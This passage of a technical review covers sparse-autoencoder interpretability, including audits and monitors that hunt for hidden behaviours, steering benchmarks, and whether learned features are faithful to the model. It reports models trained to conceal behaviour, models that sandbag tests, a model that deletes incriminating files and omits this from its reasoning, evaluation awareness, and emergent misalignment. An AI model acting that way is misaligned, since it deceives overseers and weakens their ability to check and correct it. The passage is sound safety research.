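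Later audits have used features for continuous monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system used SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It regularly sampled records of the model's behaviour during training and flagged those in which a feature's activity was in the top 1%. It then grouped the flagged records and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A feature for strategic manipulation was among those that led to a flagged episode. Some records will always be in the top 1%, even if the model behaves perfectly, so the system's value depends on the later filtering and on whether the system catches anything that reading the records would miss.

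Outside auditors may soon do more of this work. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability firm Goodfire, which had released the SAE that Sheshadri and colleagues used. The agreement shows demand for looking inside models, but it isn't evidence that separated features are the best way to do it.

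Access will also affect what an assessor can find. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the arrangement falls short of the promise. Wider access could matter a lot. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 makes its training materials public.

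### Discovering concepts and detecting them

SAEs have done badly in many tests but continue to produce useful clues. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of task. In *detection*, the researcher names a concept and the method has to find it, as in the probing experiments. In *discovery*, the researcher asks a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method has to supply the concept that answers it. That concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know in advance that it was the answer.

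They give two reasons why SAEs should be worse at detection. SAEs lose information, which Smith and colleagues also measured, and someone who can name a concept already has plenty of other ways to detect it, such as probes, though these can't discover a concept that nobody has named.

Errors also do less damage in discovery than in detection. If a feature for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a detector based on it will be poor. But a researcher who only wants an idea can take the word "surprise" from the feature's description, relabel the headlines by another method, and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks, without using the feature again.

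In a study described by Peng and colleagues, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and political speeches, selected the features that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

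In another example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Immediately after that line, before the model began the second, a feature for "rabbit" became active. The second line ended with "rabbit", and the researchers used further interventions to confirm that the model had planned the rhyme. A feature that responded to animals in general would have been much less informative.

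The distinction fits the Sonnet 4.5 audit quite well. Researchers could use the SAE to identify evaluation awareness as something to investigate, but once they had chosen it, a direction derived from two sentences worked equally well for steering. The distinction also fits the text detectors, where the features revealed that double colons mattered. Dugan and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues for the view that the main benefit of such classifiers is interpretability rather than accuracy.

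AuditBench is a problem for the view that SAEs are useful for discovery, because finding an unknown hidden behaviour is clearly a discovery task, and SAEs added little. SAEs could be better at discovery than at detection and still not be the best tool for discovery. A language model that writes hundreds of varied prompts can also find behaviours nobody thought to look for.

One likely reason for the difference is that the successful studies could rank the features. Movva and colleagues knew how many clicks each headline received, so they could select the features that predicted clicks. Anthropic had an early and a late version of the same model, so it could select the features that had changed. The agent in AuditBench had neither outcome data nor an earlier version of the model. It received features that were active on general questions, and nearly all of those features would also be active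 in a normal model. If this explanation is right, auditors should get more from SAEs when they can compare the suspect model with an earlier version or a model they already trust.

Checking a discovery afterwards can show that a suspicious feature was a false lead, but not that the SAE has no feature for the real problem. This limitation matters more to an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe to release than to a social scientist looking for a few good ideas.

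Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may consider known concepts more important or think the division is too neat. They point to studies in which SAEs also did well on known concepts. They sorted existing results into the two groups after seeing the outcomes, so new experiments designed to compare the groups would be a fairer test.

### Auditing without separated features

The easiest way to inspect many models is to read the reasoning they write before they answer. This would have been enough to raise concern about Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that it suspected a test. But written reasoning can leave things out. In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention being tested. When the researchers suppressed a direction related to testing, it deleted the files, which suggests that an unstated suspicion had influenced the original refusal. The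 steered model didn't discuss the deletion in its reasoning either. Anthropic says it has no good method for deciding when and how far to trust what a model writes about its reasoning.

Auditors can also exaggerate the differences between two versions of a model. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*. Anthropic combined the scores of a new and an old version as follows:

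$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

At α = 0, this is the new model. At α = 1, a token that the new version favours more than the old one does gets an extra boost. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier in its responses. It also became blunter, which the researchers thought might be an exaggeration of its reduced tendency to flatter people. So the method pointed to evaluation awareness without using any features. However, an amplified model may do things that neither version would do, and the method needs a suitable older version for comparison.

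Another approach is to translate activations directly into ordinary language with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In AuditBench, this was one of the two best tools that used the model's internals. For 8 of the 14 behaviours, the agent succeeded more often with the oracle than by chatting alone. On the model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with the oracle, compared with 8 with the SAE.

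An auditor can ask an oracle a question without first finding the right feature. But an oracle is a language model, so it can give a fluent answer that is wrong, perhaps by guessing from what usually appears in similar text. An SAE gives a number for each feature, which an auditor can compare across thousands of inputs or between two versions of a model. This advantage is limited because language models usually write the descriptions of SAE features, and those can be wrong too. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of both tools heavily before the agent could use it.

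Tools can also make audits less successful. One of the tools in AuditBench steered models towards honesty, using the difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults and the agent spent time investigating them. Agents that could read reports from another automated auditor spent much of their effort on the ideas in those reports and missed behaviour that they would otherwise have found.

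Prompting also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which auditors who could only chat with the models could not identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. This is a reason to look inside models, though not necessarily with separated features. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after training identified what the training was about much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting.

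No tool did well on the hardest models in AuditBench, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had been trained not to confess it using the more effective method. The average success rate was 22.2%. Most tools made the agent worse, and none beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behaviour that arises by accident in normal training could be even harder to find, because training a model to have one specific behaviour tends to change its activations in a small, easily recognised way.

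## Do separated features give better control over a model's behaviour?

Separated features usually don't give stronger control. People can change what a language model writes by editing SAE features, but prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) generally work better. Better ways of choosing which features to edit have since narrowed the gap. Features look more useful when a person needs to understand a change before making it, for instance to stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue.

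### Editing one feature

If one feature stands for one thing, changing it should change that thing alone. Raising a baseball feature should make a model write about baseball and otherwise leave its answers as good as before. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps of the edit that Templeton and colleagues used on the Golden Gate Bridge feature:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and encode the activations $x$ as feature activities.
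2. Compute the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and save the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Set the chosen feature's activity to a new value.
4. Decode the edited activities into a vector and add $e$ back.
5. Let the remaining layers run on the result. Repeat this for every token.

One source of side effects is leaving out the error $e$, which changes the model's behaviour even if nobody edits a feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Removing the errors from the main stream of activations that runs between layers severely disrupted the model.

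Adding $e$ back avoids this damage but also restores anything about baseball that the SAE failed to capture. This matters most when someone wants to remove a concept. The SAE may also have split the concept across several features, so deleting one leaves the others. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking only the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering, and suggests adding related split features.

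Overlap between features causes another problem. If the directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ have length 1, changing feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ shifts the reading along $d_j$ by

$$(f_i' - f_i)\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

Suppose the overlap $d_i \cdot d_j$ is only 0.1, and a researcher raises feature $i$ by 300, a strength within the range Jørgensen and Hansen tried. The reading for feature $j$ rises by 30. If 30 is a normal level of activity for feature $j$, later layers may respond as though feature $j$ were on. An overlap that causes little interference in ordinary use can therefore cause a lot during steering.

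### What a clean edit requires

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes an older kind of model that avoids these problems through its training. The model learns to predict concepts that people chose in advance, and then to make its final prediction from those concepts alone. One such model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and get a new grade.

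Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with radiologists' recorded values. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a 0-to-3 grading scale. Even without corrections, the networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on this task, though that isn't always the case.

The corrections worked only when the network's concepts matched the real ones. In one version, training put too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, and correcting them made the grades slightly worse. Koh and colleagues also considered adding a direct path from the image to the grade, in case the list of concepts was incomplete. With such a path, nobody can cleanly edit one concept, because the network may also be using information about bone spurs that comes directly from the image.

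An SAE's reconstruction error carries information that bypasses the features, so editing a feature may not change all the information the model encodes about that concept. Concept bottlenecks are designed to avoid this, but someone has to choose the concepts and label the training data with them.

### SAEs against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They used two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer from published descriptions of SAE features. The model had to answer ordinary instructions while also working in the concept. Another language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

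$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. A method that makes the model repeat "baseball" endlessly therefore gets no credit. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths using five instructions and tested it on five others.

They also measured how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

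| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for detection and steering together) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
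| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting has an advantage because the developers trained these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen think this can make the comparison seem unfair, but they accept that the advantage matters for most practical uses. Someone who only wants an answer about baseball has no reason to give it up. The advantage also grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both.

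Steering with the difference between average activations is a fairer comparison with the SAE, since both use a single direction. It did better than the SAE on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Computing this difference requires labelled examples, but 144 per concept were enough, and a language model can write them cheaply.

A direction that detects a concept well may still steer badly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features made detection much better but did not improve steering.

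The automatic descriptions of SAE features were part of the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that they tend to cover particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a feature's description is wrong, the SAE steers towards something else, while the other methods learn from examples of the described concept.

### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong features to steer with. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to recognisable words, from *output features*, which make the model produce recognisable words. Few features do both. For instance, one feature in Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary", but turning it up made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing "primary school". Another feature does not respond mainly to words about hair, but turning it up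 by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

One test for output features is to turn up each feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes more likely to produce the words that the feature's direction favours. With only the features that passed a strict version of this test, steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. At those layers, AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA, and just over 1.07 for prompting.

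The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. When Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, the SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because the instructions were different or the judge was inconsistent. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the averages for the other methods include all the concepts. So the result shows that some SAE features steer well, but the feature for a particular concept may not be one of them.

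Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features with the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. On several of the sites, the best-matched features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This approach requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and it again picks out concepts that the SAE represents well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, and think it is more useful for research than in products.

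The LoRA score that SAEs have to match has also risen. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, where AxBench had found about 0.64. An SAE that matches AxBench's LoRA result is probably still well behind a carefully tuned LoRA.

### Do readable dictionaries steer better?

If features are good for control because they are interpretable, more interpretable dictionaries should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE got two scores:

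- For *interpretability*, a language model described each feature and predicted from the description which new texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.
- For *steering utility*, the researchers used the AxBench score on 100 features from each SAE.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

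The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the least sparse:

| Features active per token (approx.) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs also come from three language models, so some of the agreement might reflect differences between the models.

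Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, but their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. When only features that steer well were used, the interpretability score did not help in choosing an SAE.

Arad and colleagues' distinction may explain this. The interpretability score measures whether a description predicts what activates a feature, but even an accurate description may give little information about what the feature does when someone turns it up. A score based on a feature's effects might predict steering better.

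Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more encouraging for readable features. Their labels usually matched what the features did, even without the step that tests a feature's effect on the output. Less sparse SAEs could also steer about as well as very sparse ones, possibly because the method favours features that are active through much of a post, which are more likely to represent its topic than a particular word. If so, label quality may matter more than sparsity.

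### Removing a cue that the labels can't separate

The best case for interpretable features comes from a problem where prompting and more training data of the same kind would not help. Suppose every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier could learn to recognise either profession or gender and be equally accurate on these biographies. A linear probe trained on them can't separate the two properties, because their labels are identical.

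Marks and colleagues created this situation with real biographies and a classifier built on Pythia-70M. They then used a method called SHIFT to find and remove the unwanted cue:

1. They estimated how much deleting each SAE feature would change the classifier's performance.
2. They kept the features with large effects. These features and the connections between them form a *sparse feature circuit*, which here contained 67 features.
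3. They read the texts that activated each feature, looked at the words it promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to someone's profession.
4. They deleted the 55 features that they judged irrelevant.

Deleting features one at a time would take too long, so the first step relies on an approximation. If $m$ measures performance and $f_i$ is the feature's activity, the effect of setting $f_i$ to zero is roughly

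$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

Standard software can compute this derivative for many features at once. Marks and colleagues made the estimate more accurate by using derivatives at ten points between zero and the feature's normal activity.

They tested the classifier on a balanced set that also included male nurses and female professors. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession for any combination of gender and profession. Ideally, accuracy on gender is 50%, which is chance.

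| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained on the original biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Separation clearly mattered here. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge individual neurons, but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. Deleting neurons worked much less well than deleting features, even when they chose the neurons using the balanced labels, which a real user wouldn't have. Choosing features by human judgement matched the average accuracy of choosing 55 features using those labels.

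The test was fairly easy in other ways. The model was tiny, there were only two professions, and the researchers already knew that gender was the unwanted cue. Someone who suspects gender can collect other texts with gender labels and use them to remove a gender direction without an SAE. SHIFT would be most valuable for a cue that nobody suspects, and this experiment doesn't show how often people would spot one.

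*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with a specialised SAE and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. The specialised SAE's additional features accounted for information that the general SAE had left in its error term.

### Controlling what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something its developers didn't intend. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o to give bad advice on a single subject, and it began to behave badly on others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

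The team compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after fine-tuning, and steered with the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. One of the most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. The team limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. But a simple alternative to steering also worked well. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in a model.

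Developers might prefer to prevent the problem. One approach is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, which removes chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning so that the model learns to do without them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead. They look for features that cause misbehaviour in the original model when turned one way, and reduce it in a misaligned model when turned the other way. For a feature that promotes misbehaviour when it is more active, they add to the training loss

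$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k - f_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the feature's activity in the model during training, $f_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level, so it leaves the model free to change in other ways. Features that promote misbehaviour when less active get the reverse penalty.

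Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 20 features they had found by training a model to give bad financial advice. The same features worked in other domains, such as health and law. Across six domains, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. The test was demanding because the model still had to learn to give bad advice in one domain without becoming worse elsewhere.

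The method gave a better trade-off than four alternatives, which included steering during training and a general penalty on changes to the model's outputs. Penalising random features had little or no effect. But none of the alternatives applied the same penalty to directions found without an SAE, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the SAE and how much from the penalty.

Misalignment also gradually returned when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), even with strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could now cause misalignment, and penalising those as well kept it lower. The original 20 features apparently covered only some of the ways the model could represent the bad behaviour.

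### Strong control and control that people can check

These experiments measure two benefits. The first is stronger control, meaning a bigger intended change with less damage. The second is control whose target a person can name and check before relying on it. AxBench mostly measures the first. An edit that made a model write well about baseball but also subtly changed its political views could still get full marks on AxBench.

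BLOCK-EM is also mainly evidence about strength. Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected features automatically by their effects, so the method would work just as well if nobody could say what the features meant. SHIFT requires people to understand the features, because they decide which ones a classifier may use.

A weak steering score therefore doesn't show that features are useless for checking a change. But a good score wouldn't show that people understand what they changed. A name based only on what activates a feature can also mislead people about its effects, as the "primary" feature shows. The prediction experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe would be a better test, if they compared people who have the features with people who have only a prompt or a set of training examples.

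Methods other than SAEs also let people name what they want to control. People can state their aim in a prompt, although the model may not follow it, and the contrastive vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 audit had equally clear meanings. The distinction between detection and discovery therefore also applies to control. Simpler methods are usually better for a known target, but SAEs are more useful when people need a list of possibilities to judge, as they did with the 67 features in the biography classifier.

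## Are the separated features the ones the model really uses?

A list of features helps people judge a model only if it matches what the model computes, a property researchers call *faithfulness*. A readable label doesn't establish this. Even if a feature is active only on texts about baseball, it might miss half of those texts, or the model's later layers might not use it.

Faithfulness matters less when the aim is accuracy, because a classifier that gives the right answers is useful whatever its features mean. But if separated features are valuable because they help people understand a model, unfaithful features can leave people confident in false conclusions about it.

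### Why unlabelled data can't identify the factors

The problem is older than SAEs. Locatello and colleagues proved that it affects any attempt to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data alone. Suppose the data come from two or more independent factors, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with both of these properties:

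- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- Almost everywhere, $\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ for every $i$ and $j$, so a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

The second property means that $f(z)$ is completely entangled. The first means that nobody can detect this from its distribution.

The apple codes show why this is possible. If size and colour are independent and follow the same bell curve, a plot of many apples is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape, so the sum-and-difference code has the same distribution as the separated one, and its two coordinates are also independent.

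For factors that don't follow bell curves, the proof adds a step before and after the rotation:

$$f(z) = h^{-1}\big(A\,h(z)\big), \qquad h_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_i(z_i)\big).$$

Here $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of factor $i$, and $\Phi$ is that of the standard bell curve. The function $h$ stretches each factor separately so that it follows a bell curve. The matrix $A$, which has no zero entries, then rotates the round cloud so that every coordinate mixes every factor. Finally, $h^{-1}$ reverses the stretching and restores the original distribution.

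Two programs can draw the same apples from different inputs. One receives the size and colour, while the other receives an entangled code that mixes them and unmixes it before drawing. Any given picture is equally common in both programs' output, so a method that uses only the pictures will learn the same representation in both cases. That representation can't be disentangled with respect to both programs' inputs.

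The theorem still allows success in practice. The β-VAE separated most factors of the simple shapes, but only because its built-in assumptions happened to suit the data. In experiments, Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) describes two ways to make the factors *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would determine them. Researchers can restrict how the factors combine to produce the data, for example by assuming the combination is linear, or they can assume more about the factors' distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) takes the second approach, using extra information about each data point, such as its timestamp.

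Suppose each picture comes with the name of the orchard where the apple grew. In one orchard, size and colour vary equally. In another, size varies more. Size and colour are independent in both, but the covariance between the sum-and-difference coordinates is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s) - \operatorname{Var}(c)}{2},$$

which is zero in the first orchard and positive in the second. Knowing the orchard therefore rules out the mixed code. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), such methods recover the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling or bending of each one, provided that the extra variable changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways. The original guarantees apply only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so they don't tell anyone how much is enough.

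### What sparsity adds

SAEs rely on a different assumption, that only a few features are active at a time. This can also favor separated codes over mixed ones. If only the first of two features is active, with strength 1, the separated code is $(1, 0)$ and the mixed code is $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$. The SAE's penalty measures total activity, which is 1 for the separated code and about 1.41 for the mixed one. A plot of such data looks like a cross instead of a round cloud, and its arms lie along the feature directions.

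When the dictionary is known, codes that are sparse enough are guaranteed to be unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the condition using the dictionary's *spark*, the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation vector has two different codes that each use at most $m$ features. Subtracting one such code from the other would give at most $2m$ directions whose weighted sum is zero, so the spark would be at most $2m$. However, computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general.

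An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which requires further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions. One of its conditions limits how many features each data point contains, and isolating individual features can become impossible when the conditions fail. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, but that some features shrink or vanish when they are less sparse.

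Nobody knows whether SAEs trained on language models satisfy conditions like these. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the usual encoder, which is little more than a weighted sum and a threshold, may be too simple to find the right code even when the dictionary is right.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. If "thunder" and "lightning" were always active together and equally strong, a single "storm" direction would reconstruct the activations perfectly with half as many active features. Later layers of the model might still use the two for different purposes, but the SAE gets no information from those layers.

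So sparsity makes it reasonable to hope for the right features but doesn't guarantee them. Researchers have to test whether an SAE found them.

### Good scores without the right features

The most direct test uses artificial activations made from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of features and level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a *cosine similarity* above 0.8 with it, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

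When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none. An SAE's design can therefore greatly affect how many of the true features it finds, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that it found the right ones.

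This test may have been harder than a real model because the features had random directions with no helpful structure. But it was also easier in some ways, since the features were independent and the activations really were sparse sums.

For real language models, the same study relied on its comparison between trained and partly frozen SAEs, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. If the standard scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the trained SAEs should do much better. The results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma were:

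| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test checks whether swapping features can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language it gives as French. Interpretability scores, which measure how well feature descriptions predict activity, were also close, at 90% for the trained SAE and 88% for the version with directions kept near their starting values.

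However, that version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE could therefore learn a lot about the model within the limit, which makes its good scores less surprising than those of the fully random versions. Those versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but their probing scores show how easily a large dictionary can contain a feature that correlates with a given concept.

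Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A random copy has learned nothing about language, yet its features often got interpretability scores similar to those of the trained model. As a check, they gave a trained model a new random input vector each time a word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

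This is probably because even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. The word "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to it, and a description of that feature will predict its activity very well. The description is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. The experiment shows that a good description isn't enough to prove that a feature reflects learned computation, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

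Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure monosemanticity. One popular interpretability score for image features measures the similarity between images that activate the same feature. Filus and Pokuciński found that the score depends heavily on which network computes the similarity.

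### Different training runs find different features

If SAEs discovered a model's own list of features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their dictionary directions did too.

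SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest partner in another SAE, however, responded to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

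The unshared features could still be correct, since two SAEs could each find a different part of the same long list of features. If so, each SAE has missed many features, and training more SAEs should eventually complete the list. But as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, the number of features unique to one SAE fell slowly and seemed to level off above zero.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have thought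 the SAEs were nearly equivalent. In another design, a feature for words about medical topics was paired with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

### Can better analysis or training solve this?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the disagreement is less serious than it seems. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule and a different model and SAEs.

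The unstable features also mattered less on average. They tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and were active less than half as often as stable ones. To allow for this difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

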